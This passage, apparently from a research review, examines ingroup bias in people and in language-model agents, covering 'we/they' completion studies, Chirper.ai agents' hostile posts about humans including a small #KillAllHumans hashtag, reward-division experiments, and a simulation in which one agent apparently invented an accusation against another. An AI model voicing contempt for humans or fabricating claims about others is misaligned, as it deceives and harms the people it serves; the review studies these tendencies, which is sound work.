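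The effect was 0.19 when one person simply gave money to another, as in the minimal-group task, but 0.42 when each person's outcome depended on what both did. This fits the idea, a rival to social identity theory, that people help their own group because they expect its members to help them back. Balliet and colleagues also found support for ingroup favoritism, rather than outgroup derogation, as the motive.

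*Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* reports one exception. People played a game in which both partners do best if both cooperate, and they cooperated less with outgroup members than with strangers who belonged to neither group. The researchers had not expected this and noted that others had seldom observed it.

Favoritism can still do a lot of harm. Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014), in *With malice toward none*, argue that it is a prime cause of discrimination, because helping members of an advantaged group produces unequal treatment at least as readily as harming everyone else does. Brewer cites studies in which people gave outgroup members less help and less benefit of the doubt. She thinks many of the most virulent forms of racism do involve hatred, but claims that loyalty to a group doesn't produce that hatred by itself.

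These experiments are a better guide to how agents might allocate money or help than to what they might write. A person who cooperates less with an outgroup has not necessarily expressed an opinion of it, and someone can post an insult in a forum without giving anything up.

### What else it takes

Brewer argues that loyalty to a group can become hostility when its members believe that an outgroup threatens them, whether or not it does. Attachment to the group and hostility to the outgroup can then strengthen each other. John Duckitt and Thobi Mphuthing found a pattern like this in South Africa. Black South Africans who identified more strongly with their group had more negative attitudes towards Afrikaners, whom they saw as their opponent, but not towards English-speaking whites or whites in general. By analogy, an agent might be more hostile to humans in a thread about owners who delete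 agents than in one about owners who write vague instructions, even if both threads make its identity as an agent equally prominent.

Competition adds hostility, as it did in Sherif's camps, but losing does not always do so. Tajfel and Turner cite studies in which the losers raised their opinion of the winners, and suggest that people accept defeat if they consider the contest fair. Brewer expects more antagonism in a society where a single division splits everyone into two groups than in one where people who differ in religion may share a profession or a neighborhood. A forum where every account is supposed to be an agent, and every absent party is a human, comes close to having such a single division.

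Moral superiority is a less certain cause of hostility. Brewer argues that when a group treats its own rules as absolute, it comes to despise people who don't follow them. But *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup* used an economic game to test groups formed around moral beliefs. Their members favored their own side more strongly than members of other kinds of groups did, but were no more hostile to the other side. The experiment doesn't show what happens when one side believes the other has actually wronged it, which is the usual subject of a grievance thread.

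People also need to feel that hostility is acceptable. *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Pechar and Kranton, 2017) reviewed minimal-group experiments since 1970 to see what made discrimination stronger or weaker. Some of the strongest evidence concerned norms that experimenters had reminded participants of beforehand. A conversation that changes what seems normal could therefore change how much people discriminate, even without a new threat or contest.

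### From anger at an act to contempt for a group

Anger and contempt can follow from the same offense, but they involve different judgments. An angry person objects to what someone did and usually wants them to behave differently. Contempt arises when a person's or group's character seems bad and unlikely to change, according to *Contempt*, a review of research on the emotion. Complaining to them then seems unlikely to help, so the contemptuous person tries to exclude them instead.

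Agneta Fischer and Ira Roseman compared anger and contempt in three studies in 2007. The two emotions often occurred together. Angry people were more likely to attack in the short term but tended to reconcile later, whereas contemptuous people rejected the other person in both the short and long term. Contempt could also develop from earlier anger at the same person. People were more likely to feel contempt when they weren't close to the offender, felt they had no control over the offender's behavior, and blamed the offender's character.

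Suppose someone ignores a colleague's report, and the colleague complains. If the offender apologizes and reads the next report, expressing anger has worked. If he ignores that one too, the colleague may stop asking why and conclude that he is a careless person. Complaining then seems pointless, and contempt plausibly replaces anger.

This explains only contempt for one person. Tajfel and Turner offer a reason why people might extend it to his whole group. The more people deal with one another as members of groups, the more they treat members of the other group as interchangeable. A second complaint about a different offender then looks like a repeat of the first. In the invented thread about ignored summaries, the agents had different owners, none of whom had necessarily ignored anything twice. The offense looked repeated because the complaints appeared one after another.

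Contempt may not lead to aggression. Brewer associates it with avoidance, and notes that groups have lived in mutual contempt for long periods without fighting. A thread could therefore become more contemptuous while containing fewer threats and insults. Brewer adds that the prospect of closer contact can turn contempt into hatred.

### How discussion makes hostility normal

Research by Laura Smith and Tom Postmes is the closest human parallel to a grievance thread. They began with the finding that people discriminate less when handing out punishments than when handing out rewards. In a preliminary study, participants found fines less legitimate and less pleasant to allocate than rewards. If that reluctance comes from a norm, a group might be able to overcome it through discussion.

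Smith and Postmes (2009), in *Intra-group interaction and the development of norms which promote inter-group hostility*, asked people to divide money between their own group and another group, first individually and then in groups that had to agree. Some divided rewards and others imposed fines. For some participants, the other group had obstructed their own group's advancement.

Obstruction was enough to remove people's usual reluctance to discriminate through fines. Without obstruction, people were reluctant at first, but after discussion the groups discriminated more with fines than with rewards. Discrimination was more severe in groups whose norms endorsed hostility. Group polarization alone would not predict the reversal after discussion. If discussion had only strengthened the initial tendencies, discrimination should have remained greater with rewards.

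The role of norms is harder to establish than the reversal itself, because a group that has just agreed to fine its rivals may describe hostility as acceptable to justify what it did. *The Impact of Intra-Group Interaction on Identity and Action* (Smith, 2008), the doctoral thesis behind this work, partly addresses this problem with experiments that vary the conversation.

In one study, people either discussed immigrants in a group or thought about them individually, and the discussion shaped stereotypes that led to support for anti-immigrant policies. A second study compared groups that discussed an irrelevant topic, the stereotype of an outgroup, or the stereotype and what to do about the outgroup. Only those who discussed just the stereotype became significantly more hostile. Discussing an irrelevant topic should also have brought people closer, so closeness could not explain the whole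 effect. Smith attributed the increase in hostility to social validation, meaning that people took others' agreement as evidence that the stereotype was true. A third study found the same pattern in people's behavior.

Talk of action had less effect than talk of character, possibly because a proposal gives people something to disagree about. People can simply agree that "they are careless", but "we should stop working for them" raises questions about whether it would work and whether it would be fair. In a later experiment, however, people who saw others agree on an extreme course of action became more willing to support a moderate one. The content of the proposal seems to have mattered less there than whether the group appeared to agree on it.

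In that experiment and one other, participants watched short films of people like themselves having a discussion instead of taking part in one. In the other experiment, Smith kept the content the same but varied whether the speakers reached agreement on the stereotype. Viewers identified with the speakers, and thought the group had a norm of taking action, only when the discussion ended in agreement. If an agent responded to a thread as the viewers did to the films, five replies agreeing with a complaint would affect it more than the same points made in an unresolved argument.

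Discussion can also work against a stereotype. Smith and Postmes (2011), in *Shaping stereotypical behaviour through the discussion of social stereotypes*, asked some women why men are better at mathematics and others why men are not. The women answered either individually or in groups and then took a mathematics test. Scores were highest among those who had challenged the stereotype together and lowest among those who had affirmed it together. Whether a group challenged or affirmed the stereotype depended largely on which question it was asked. The wording of an opening post may affect a thread in the same way, since "why do humans never listen?" invites more one-sided examples than the open question "do humans listen?"

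The parallel is incomplete because Smith and Postmes required their groups to reach agreement, whereas anyone on a forum can post and leave. Most threads on Moltbook never got past direct replies to the opening post, so agents rarely went back and forth long enough to settle anything. Still, a row of agreeing replies could look like a consensus to the next reader.

### A wider "we"

In their common ingroup identity model, Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio reasoned that if people give extra goodwill to whoever they count as "us", then getting them to count more people as "us" should extend that goodwill. People can keep favoring their own group as long as they include more people in it.

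In a 1989 experiment, Gaertner, Dovidio and colleagues formed groups of three and then brought pairs of these groups together. They arranged each meeting so that the six people would see themselves as two groups, as one larger group or as separate individuals. The last two arrangements both reduced bias. People who saw themselves as one group liked the former outsiders more, while those who saw themselves as individuals liked their former teammates less. One would expect the first result if the original bias was mainly favoritism toward people's own group.

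Brewer doubts how far this can go, because she thinks people want both to belong and to be distinct, and very large groups such as humanity satisfy only the first wish. People who value their group's distinctness may resist cooperation because it threatens to blur the boundary between groups. Common goals can also backfire, because they require each group to rely on another that it doesn't yet trust. She sees more promise in a society where group memberships overlap. She and Michael Silver asked more than 200 American students to name the five groups that mattered most to them, and the students gave widely varying combinations. Students with stronger loyalty to one group tended to have stronger loyalty to their others.

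An agent can also write as a member of different groups, such as the AI agents on a forum, specialists in some subject, or a team made up of itself and its owner. "My human and I finished the report" includes the human in the agent's group, while "my human ignored my summary" does not. If agents respond to such wording as people do, the same agent should write more kindly about humans after the first sentence than after the second, even with the same model and persona.

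## 2023 to 2025: "we" and "they" in language models, and opinions about humans on Chirper.ai

Pronouns alone can change the tone of what a language model writes. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". One version of GPT-2, for example, wrote "We are a group of talented young people".

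After discarding very short sentences and near-repeats, the researchers kept 1,000 "We are" sentences and 1,000 "They are" sentences per model. A separate classifier labeled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. The researchers called it ingroup solidarity if "We are" sentences were more likely to be positive, and outgroup hostility if "They are" sentences were more likely to be negative.

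Of the 56 models that could work from the two opening words alone, all but four showed solidarity and all but six showed hostility. The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these increases are larger than the corresponding increases in plain percentages. If 30% of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 45% of the "We are" sentences would be. If 20% of the "We are" sentences were negative, about 35% of the "They are" sentences would be.

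The table compares these results with human-written sentences and with models that the researchers trained further on posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The conversations come from two public collections of chats between people and models.

| Who wrote the sentences | Higher odds of positive after "We are" | Higher odds of negative after "They are" |
|---|---|---|
| People, in four collections of web text | 68% | 70% |
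| Models, from the opening words alone | 93% | 115% |
| Three model families before training on partisan posts | 86% | 83% |
| The same families after that training | 361% | 550% |
| Models in real conversations | 80% | 57% |
| People in the same conversations | 86% | 158% |

Hu and colleagues' evidence of "hostility" is weaker than the word suggests, because both measures compare the same two sets of sentences. The study had no neutral third set to serve as a baseline, as the unlabeled stranger does in experiments with people, so the figures can't separate favoring "us" from disparaging "them".

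Most of the 56 were base models, which have learned only to predict the next piece of text. To make commercial chatbots, developers train base models further on examples of instructions with good answers (instruction tuning) and usually on people's judgments of which answers are better (preference tuning). Instruction-tuned models showed less hostility than their base versions but no clear difference in solidarity, while preference-tuned models tended to show less of both.

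Some of the difference for preference-tuned models may come from the prompt. They received a request with a random sentence from the web as context, whereas their base versions completed the bare words. Among the few models that could handle both prompts, the longer one lowered both measures for J2-Jumbo-Instruct and raised both for Google's text-bison, so its effect is hard to predict.

The models Hu and colleagues tested are now old; the best known were GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) gave a similar test to five newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok-3.0. All of them favored "us", and all but DeepSeek-3.1 showed hostility to "them", though the favoritism was generally stronger. GPT-4.1 scored the sentences, including its own, on a scale from 0 to 100, and its scores differed from people's by 12.6 points on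 average, so small differences between the models mean little. But the newer models clearly showed the same basic pattern that Hu and colleagues had found.

### Why predicting text is enough

A language model learns how likely each next word is, given the text so far. If people write "proud" more often after "We are" and "lazy" more often after "They are", a model that predicts their writing well will tend to follow the same pattern. If 42% of the "We are" sentences in its training text were positive, and 30% of the "They are" sentences, a model that reproduced those percentages would have 69% higher odds of writing a positive sentence after "We are" than after "They are". That is almost exactly the figure for people's web text. Social identity theory explains this preference by people's wish to think well of themselves, but a model could acquire it without that wish.

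The results fit this explanation. Among the models that completed the bare words, 44 showed solidarity statistically indistinguishable from the human average, and 42 showed hostility similar to the human average. *Large language models act as if they are part of a group* (Savcisens, 2025), a commentary on the study, also named biased training text as the likely source.

Hu and colleagues got better evidence by changing the training text. Training on partisan posts made the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families much more biased, especially in sentences about "them". The researchers then trained the smallest GPT-2 on the same posts with some sentences removed. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us", or half of the negative ones about "them", made little difference. Removing all of either kind reduced the bias further. With both kinds removed, the model was about as biased as before any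 partisan training, or less so, and its bias in favor of "us" had almost disappeared.

This account explains the tone of "we" and "they", but not whom an agent means by them. People wrote most of the text that these models learned from, so "we" in that text usually refers to some group of people. A model could just as easily continue "We are" with a sentence about humanity. For a model to use "we" for AI agents, something in its instructions or in the thread has to make that meaning likely. Once a thread has established that "they" are humans, habits learned from human quarrels could make the next sentence about humans harsher. Hu and colleagues tested single sentences, not threads, so their results can't show how large that effect would be.

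The tendencies to praise "us" and to disparage "them" also seem to be partly separate inside a model. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, examined two versions of GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributed to the positive or negative tone of its next word. Of the 300 most important connections, 76% were the same for praising "us" and disparaging "them" in the smallest GPT-2, compared with only 33% in Llama-3 8B. Brewer similarly found that people's regard for their own group didn't predict how much distance they wanted from others.

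Interfering with the most important 1% of connections in Llama-3 8B cut the measured bias by 36%, compared with 10% for the same number of random connections. But it also damaged the model's general command of language, which may explain part of the reduction. The researchers say their results don't show that models have social identities.

### Giving a model a side

An agent's persona can include membership in a group. Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this in *Persona Setting Pitfall* by telling models that they were Republicans or Democrats. The models then rated six statements of Republican values and six of Democratic values from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The researchers put each statement to each model 100 times. The table shows the average ratings from GPT-4o, the main model in the study.

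| Statements | No assigned identity | Told it is a Republican | Told it is a Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican values | −1.53 | 0.90 | −2.54 |
| Democratic values | 2.43 | −0.54 | 2.84 |

In the role of a Republican, GPT-4o moved 2.43 points towards Republican statements and 2.97 points away from Democratic ones. In the role of a Democrat, it moved 0.41 points towards Democratic statements and about 1 point away from Republican ones. Dong and colleagues concluded that outgroup bias was at least as strong as ingroup bias.

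The limits of the rating scale account for most of the difference between the two changes. GPT-4o already rated Democratic statements at 2.43, so a Democratic identity could raise that rating by at most 0.57, but it could lower the rating of Republican statements by as much as 1.47. The actual changes were 72% and roughly 69% of those maximums. For the Republican identity, they were 54% and 55%. By this measure, each identity changed the ratings of both sides' statements about equally.

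What Dong and colleagues call outgroup bias is also quite different from hostility. GPT-4o rejected statements such as one that marijuana possession should not be a crime, but a person could reject that statement without thinking less of those who agree with it. The prompt had partly told GPT-4o to do this, by describing the Republican as someone who "believe[s]" in fewer government services and a free market, and the Democrat as someone who wants more services. When the researchers removed either the party label or the description of beliefs, the same patterns appeared but were much smaller. Telling a model "You are an AI agent" gives it no comparable list of opinions about humans. If an agent told only this starts to disparage humans, the opinions must come from somewhere else, such as stories about AI in its training data or the posts it has just read.

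Newer models also respond to partisan identities, but in different ways. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.1 and a Gemini model played Republicans and Democrats who had read briefing material. GPT-5.1's answers moved in the opposite direction from people's when the questions named the opposing party, and Gemini's did so when the questions named its own party. The researchers concluded that GPT-5.1 was following a stereotype that partisans are hostile to the other side, while Gemini was following a stereotype that they are loyal to their own. The same identity may therefore make one model harsher towards an outgroup and another only kinder to its ingroup.

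Agreement may affect a model's choices more than a group label. In *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025) used language models to recreate a 1966 experiment in which a participant discussed an issue with four people, two Black and two White. One person of each race agreed with the participant and the other disagreed. The participant then chose two of the four to have coffee with or, in another version, to work with. There are six possible pairs, so about 17% of random choices would be the two who agreed. People chose that pair in 20% to 40% of cases in the coffee version and 58% to 62% in the work version. Averaged over both versions, GPT-3.5 chose it 93% of the time, Qwen-2.5 67% and Llama-3 66%.

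Borah and colleagues describe this as an amplified human tendency. That fits GPT-3.5, but the other two models' averages are only slightly above the human figures for choosing coworkers. When the researchers replaced race with age, gender or arbitrary labels such as A and B, the models still favored those who agreed with them. The researchers also had groups of four agents from the same political party judge whether news items were true, and the agents' judgments became less accurate after discussion.

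If agents on a forum choose company this way, those that complain about humans will tend to answer one another, and complaints will cluster through choice alone. All three models are old, and GPT-3.5, which had the strongest preference, is the oldest. In January 2026, *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* moved from political groups to humans and AI agents, using a task in which agents divide rewards.

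### Opinions about humans on Chirper.ai

These experiments lasted for a few exchanges at most, while the agents on Chirper.ai followed and answered one another for over a year. Most of the agents ran on GPT-3.5 in the first month (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*). The platform showed an agent 20 posts and prompted it to choose one to three to react to. The 20 posts were drawn at random from the agent's search results, posts that mentioned it, posts by accounts it followed, popular posts and random ones.

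Hashemi and Macy studied posts from April 2023 to May 2024 and found that humans were the seventh most popular topic. Posts about humans contained less joy than posts in general (down 25.5%) and more anger (up 5%), disgust (up 3.1%) and fear (up 2.9%), but also more optimism (up 12.5%). The comparison probably makes posts about humans look especially angry, because many of the other posts were about things like cats and food. An emotion classifier also doesn't identify the target of the anger, so a post that condemns a war on behalf of its victims would count as an angry post about humans.

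To measure opinions more directly, Hashemi and Macy had GPT-4o Mini rate each post as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1) towards humans, then averaged the scores for each agent. The averages clustered near −1 and +1. Every account on the platform belonged to an AI agent. If that shared identity had been the main influence on the agents' opinions, one would expect a single cluster leaning against humans.

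The poles may be less extreme than they look. An agent with one relevant post can score only −1, 0 or 1, so agents that seldom mentioned humans would often score −1 or 1 even if their opinions were mild. Hashemi and Macy included only agents with at least five political posts when they measured political leanings, but they mention no such minimum for opinions about humans. The two poles also don't establish group polarization, because each score covers the whole period and can't show whether opinions changed.

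The most extreme slogan, #KillAllHumans, was used by only 91 agents, about 0.3% of those studied, in posts about a fictional "Human Extinction Celebration". #AIRights involved 1,833 agents, or nearly 6%, and its posts called for equality and described humans and AI as living in symbiosis. The agent that started #AIRights had 71 followers, compared with an average of about 38, while the agent that started #KillAllHumans had nine. Hashemi and Macy suggest that this difference in position helped #AIRights spread and kept #KillAllHumans local. With only two hashtags to compare, it is equally possible that most agents were unwilling to repeat a call to kill all humans.

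Hashemi and Macy defined a toxic post as one with a toxicity score above 0.5, and found that 31% of agents wrote at least one. These agents clustered together only weakly. The usual measure of clustering, the assortativity coefficient, is 1 if accounts connect only to their own kind and 0 if they connect at random. For toxic and non-toxic agents it was 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two networks of human Twitter users. When the researchers compared agents with at least four toxic posts to agents with none, the coefficient rose to 0.100, compared with 0.200 and 0.228 for people.

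Clustering would probably be stronger than this if toxicity spread easily from an agent to its followers. The evidence is limited, though, because a single toxic post put an agent in the toxic group, and agents wrote about 220 posts each on average. Such a loose definition would hide some real clustering. Of the agents that wrote toxic posts, 80% received slightly more likes, views and comments on their other posts than on their toxic ones, while the remaining 20% received far more on their toxic posts.

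### Did connected agents make one another more alike?

Hashemi and Macy's main evidence for social influence is that connected agents posted increasingly similar content. The researchers represented each agent's posts as a list of numbers that captures the posts' meaning, and measured how closely the lists matched. The similarity between an agent and the accounts it was connected to grew about sixfold over a year of connection. It also grew among the 4,805 agents that had no written persona, so similar personas can't be the whole explanation.

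Even so, the average could grow without any agent influencing another. Only pairs that connected near the start of the study could have been connected for a year by its end, so the early and late averages describe different pairs. Suppose nine pairs have a similarity of 0.1 and a tenth has 0.6, for an average of 0.15. If only the tenth pair is still active a year later, the average quadruples to 0.6, although no pair's similarity has changed.

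Agents across the whole platform may also have drifted in the same direction. Their posts became easier for a detector to recognize as AI-written over time. Hashemi and Macy think the agents were reinforcing one another's style, but a change in the underlying models could have had the same effect. Fadaei and colleagues report that the platform ran its agents on a pool of different models. A general drift would make unconnected agents more alike too, so the sixfold increase would be much stronger evidence of influence if connected agents had converged faster than unconnected ones over the same months.

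Hashemi and Macy also found that agents' posts resembled their original personas less over time. Influence from other agents could explain this, but each agent also read its own past posts, so an early departure from the persona could have led to further ones. *Are you in a Masquerade?* describes the platform as gradually refining each account's characteristics, so the platform's design may also have caused some of the change.

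In Chirper.ai's first 28 days, there was little sign that contact made agents more alike. A study of 33,299 agents by He and colleagues found communities divided mainly by language. Among the 17,746 agents that wrote mostly in English, agents resembled their own community slightly more than they resembled English-writing agents in general. Pairs that engaged with each other more often also posted more similar content, but engagement accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in similarity. This link was weakest on day 28.

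That figure understates what happened between agents that interacted, because most pairs never did. New agents also kept joining, which could have masked convergence among the older ones. He and colleagues counted dislikes as engagement along with likes and follows, so a pair that objected to each other could count as highly engaged. They left social influence to later research. Their result is consistent with that of Fadaei and colleagues, who could detect peer influence on gendered language only later in the year.

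Even firm evidence that agents influence the content of each other's posts would not settle the question about hostility, because agents that converge on the same subjects and vocabulary may only come to share an enthusiasm for something harmless, such as cats.

### Predicting an agent's view of humans

Hashemi and Macy tested what best predicts an agent's opinion of humans. They selected 1,000 agents whose average opinion was positive and 1,000 whose average opinion was negative, trained a small language model on most of them, and kept 200 for the final test. The model reached an F1 score of 80.1 when given only the agent's persona, and 83.3 when also given the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbors in the follow network.

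F1 combines two measures of success. Precision is the share of the agents labeled positive that really are positive, and recall is the share of all positive agents that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, suppose 100 of the 200 test agents are positive. The model labels 70 agents positive and is right about 68 of them. Its precision is 68/70, or 0.97, and its recall is 68/100, or 0.68, which gives an F1 of 0.80, usually written as 80. Labeling every agent positive would give an F1 of 67. The model scored 80.1 from the persona alone, so the descriptions people wrote already contained a good deal of information about how their agents would regard humans.

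Adding the neighbors helped much less, raising the share of agents that the model classified correctly from 83.1% to 85.3%, or four or five more agents out of 200. A different random set of 200 could easily shift either percentage by two or three points. Both versions of the model were presumably tested on the same agents, which would make the difference between them more reliable than that variation suggests, but it is still small.

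Even a larger gain would not have shown that the agents radicalized one another, because Chirper.ai's agents tended to follow agents that already resembled them. A neighbor's opinion can therefore provide information about an agent that its persona leaves out. Almost all of the gain came from the neighbors' opinions, and with those alone the score was 83.3. This would be expected whether agents adopted their neighbors' opinions or chose neighbors who shared theirs.

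The prediction also can't show whether an agent or its neighbor was negative first, because each score averages an agent's posts over the whole period. And because the model chose only between positive and negative, an agent that went from grumbling about humans to despising them would count as negative throughout. To detect radicalization, researchers would need each agent's opinion before and after it began reading its neighbors' posts, and preferably control over which posts it saw. Hashemi and Macy acknowledge that their work is "descriptive rather than causal".

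Hashemi and Macy ran one controlled comparison, but it varied the agents' instructions instead of their neighbors. They asked 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again. They first told half of the agents to consider how the post could affect others' emotions, and those agents were 43% less willing to share it. The agents only stated what they would do, and the researchers did not check what they later posted.

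## January to May 2026: experiments on whether agents treat humans as an outgroup

Tajfel's reward task lets researchers control whom an agent believes it is dealing with, which nobody did on Chirper.ai. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Zongwei Wang and colleagues gave a version of the task to 64 agents, the same number as Tajfel's schoolboys. In the first setting, the researchers split the agents at random into two equal groups. In the second, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, although no people took part.

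In each trial, an agent divided points between two recipients by picking one of 13 columns in a matrix. When the recipients belonged to different groups, low-numbered columns favored the agent's own group, high-numbered columns favored the other group, and column 7 gave both the same number of points. In some trials, both recipients came from the same group. These trials show how the agents chose when group membership couldn't matter.

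In the equal-penalty matrix, for example, column 7 gives each recipient 12 points. Column 4 gives the ingroup member 15 and the outgroup member 9, so an agent that picks it over column 7 shifts three points from the outgroup member to the ingroup member and puts its own group six points ahead. For each point the ingroup gains, the outgroup loses about two points in the double-penalty matrix and about half a point in the half-penalty matrix.

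| Matrix | Mean column, other group made up of agents | Mean column, other group described as human |
|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal-penalty | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half-penalty | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients came from the same group, the agents' mean column choice was between 6.47 and 7.05. The means were significantly lower in all three matrices when the agents chose between their own group and another group of agents, but not when they chose between their own group and humans. In the equal-penalty matrix, they put their own group about 5.7 points ahead of the other agents, but only about half a point ahead of humans. When Wang and colleagues swapped the two rows of that matrix, the agents preferred the high-numbered columns instead, so they weren't simply drawn to low numbers.

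### Helping one group or harming the other

The three exchange rates offer some evidence about motive. An agent that wanted to hurt the other group would have its best opportunity in the double-penalty matrix, where it could leave an outgroup member with up to 21 fewer points. The next table compares the column nearest to each mean in the all-agent setting with column 7.

| Matrix | Nearest column pays (own, other) | Column 7 pays (own, other) | Outgroup member's loss | Largest possible loss |
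|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 4, −5 | 0, 0 | 5 | 21 |
| Equal-penalty | 15, 9 | 12, 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Half-penalty | 11, −10 | −2, −2 | 8 | 12 |

The agents imposed about a quarter of the possible loss in the double-penalty matrix, half in the equal-penalty matrix and two thirds in the half-penalty matrix. They were most biased where helping their own group hurt the other group least. This looks more like favoritism that weakens as the harm to others grows than like a wish to do harm.

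In the half-penalty matrix, however, agents had other reasons to avoid the middle column. That column, column 7, takes two points from each recipient, so an agent that chooses it makes its own group member worse off. The two recipients' combined total is also higher in column 1 (5 points) than in column 7 (−4), so an agent that wanted the largest total would avoid column 7.

The matrices also cannot rule out derogation. Column 1 always gives the ingroup member the most and the outgroup member the least, so an agent would pick it whether it wanted to help its own group or hurt the other. The agents were also willing to take points away from the outgroup, whereas people become much more reluctant to discriminate when they are dividing something unpleasant. One agent gave 19 points to a member of its own group and −14 to a member of the other. It explained, "I want to support my own group member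 the most," and did not complain about the other group.

The bias between the agent groups grew over repeated rounds, while the differences in behavior towards humans faded. Each agent wrote a short reflection after every trial and kept it in memory. Wang and colleagues think these notes reinforced the bias. The growth in bias is not evidence of group polarization, since the task involved no discussion.

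The agents' fairness towards humans depended on their believing that the other group really was human, and some bias returned when they doubted it.

### Agents playing schoolchildren

The experiment hardly tested whether agents side with other agents, though its title suggests that they did. In the prompts, each agent was a middle-school student at a boarding school, with a name, interests and personality traits. One agent called a fellow group member "my classmate." The bias between "agent groups" was therefore a bias between groups of pretend students. An agent playing a schoolchild also has little reason to see humans as an outgroup.

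Wang and colleagues attribute the fair treatment of humans to a norm the model learned in training. This is plausible, but the word "human" may also have made the model suspect that its attitude to people was being tested. To test for a shared identity as AI, the researchers would have had to tell the agents that they were AI and then let them divide points between an AI and a human.

Other details of the set-up could have encouraged favoritism. The prompt told each agent that its final outcome depended on how others allocated points to it, which gave it a reason to support a group that might support it in return. The model may also have recognized the set-up as one of psychology's best-known experiments and behaved as it thought a participant should. All the agents ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed.

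A persona can also affect whether a model will do the task. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B refused to divide rewards in 23.8% of trials without a persona, 2.5% with an agreeable persona and 1.9% with a disagreeable one. Results from agents that play students may therefore not apply to the same model without a persona.

### How people treat an AI

Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, tested the reverse, whether people discriminate against AI. They recruited 500 American adults online. Each participant judged whether the number of dots on a screen was above or below a given value, then learned whether another participant had made the same judgment. About half believed the other participant was a human, and the rest believed it was an AI. Each participant then decided how to allocate funds to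 the other.

Three scores measured discrimination on a scale from −12 to 12, where a positive score means favoring a recipient who agreed. The averages towards the AI were 3.46, 1.26 and 3.04. People treated human recipients almost identically, with an estimated difference between the two conditions of 0.05 (interval −0.52 to 0.61). The researchers had predicted more discrimination against the AI. Participants who trusted AI less didn't discriminate against it more.

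Agreement affected how people treated the recipient, but whether the recipient was an AI did not. The result only covers a situation where people knew almost nothing else about the recipient, and 32 of the 500 doubted that the other participant existed or questioned the story about paying an AI. Unlike in Wang and colleagues' experiment, nobody belonged to a named group or had to choose between a human and an AI. Still, neither experiment found that the distinction between humans and AI was enough to produce discrimination between them.

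### Who gets a compliment

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, studied agents that exchanged short messages, which are better evidence than points of how agents write to one another. Each simulation had 20 agents, split evenly between two groups called Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, the program paired one agent with a random partner. The agent could compliment its partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, reply neutrally, criticize, or gossip about someone else.

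The program also kept a score from 0 to 1 for how much each agent trusted each of the others, starting at 0.5. A compliment raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, criticism lowered it by 0.15, and a neutral reply left it unchanged. The agents saw these scores before they acted.

Lee compared three conditions. Agents did not see their partners' group labels in the first condition but did in the second. The third added scarcity by allowing each agent to cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns. Lee ran each condition 20 times, with different random seeds, on each of six models. The table shows how much more the agents trusted their own group than the other group at the end.

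| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Labels visible, with scarcity | Effect of visible labels (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 4.52 |
| Falcon 3 10B | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 2.42 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 2.41 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 2.98 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.84 |

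All six models favored their own group when they could see the labels, but Qwen3's gap was seven times OLMo's. The values of d can't be compared with the much smaller 0.32 found for people's cooperation, because Lee divided the average change by how much that change varied between matched runs of the same simulation. A large d therefore means that the labels had a consistent effect, even if the effect was small. For Gemma, a d of 2.98 corresponds to a gap of 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1.

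Lee describes these gaps as small preferences that compounded over 500 turns, but a rough calculation suggests that the preferences added up without compounding. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so each pair met about 2.6 times on average. Qwen3's agents gained 0.054 more trust per turn with ingroup partners than with outgroup partners. Over 2.6 meetings, that adds up to 0.14, which is more than the final gap of 0.10. The total also exceeds the final gap for each of the other five models. The gap kept growing because the agents kept meeting, and they need not have become more biased over time.

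The agents showed their bias by withholding friendliness. One Qwen3 agent greeted a Tilon agent neutrally, without contempt, and on the next turn complimented a fellow Kappa agent that it trusted equally. Hiding the labels provides a baseline that Wang and colleagues' experiment lacked. Falcon's agents trusted one another at 0.671 on average when labels were hidden. With labels visible, they trusted their own group at 0.670 and the other group at 0.624. For this model, the labels lowered trust in the other group and did not raise trust within the agents' own group.

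Scarcity did not produce hostility. The trust gap did not grow in any model and shrank noticeably in several, and criticism and gossip made up at most about 0.1% of actions towards either group. Some of the shrinkage was automatic, because the limit gave agents fewer chances to be generous to anyone. Unlike the boys in Sherif's camps, the groups were also not competing for anything, because one agent's cooperation took nothing from the others.

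In a separate set of simulations, Lee told the agents that the groups were competing and that sticking together could benefit them. The Qwen3 agents then began to gossip, more often when their partner was from the other group. In one run, a Tilon agent told a Kappa agent that a third agent "was careless with the resources last week." Nothing in the simulation's rules corresponds to such an incident, so the agent apparently made it up. Given the same instructions, the Llama, Mistral and Gemma agents complimented almost everyone, and their trust gaps nearly disappeared.

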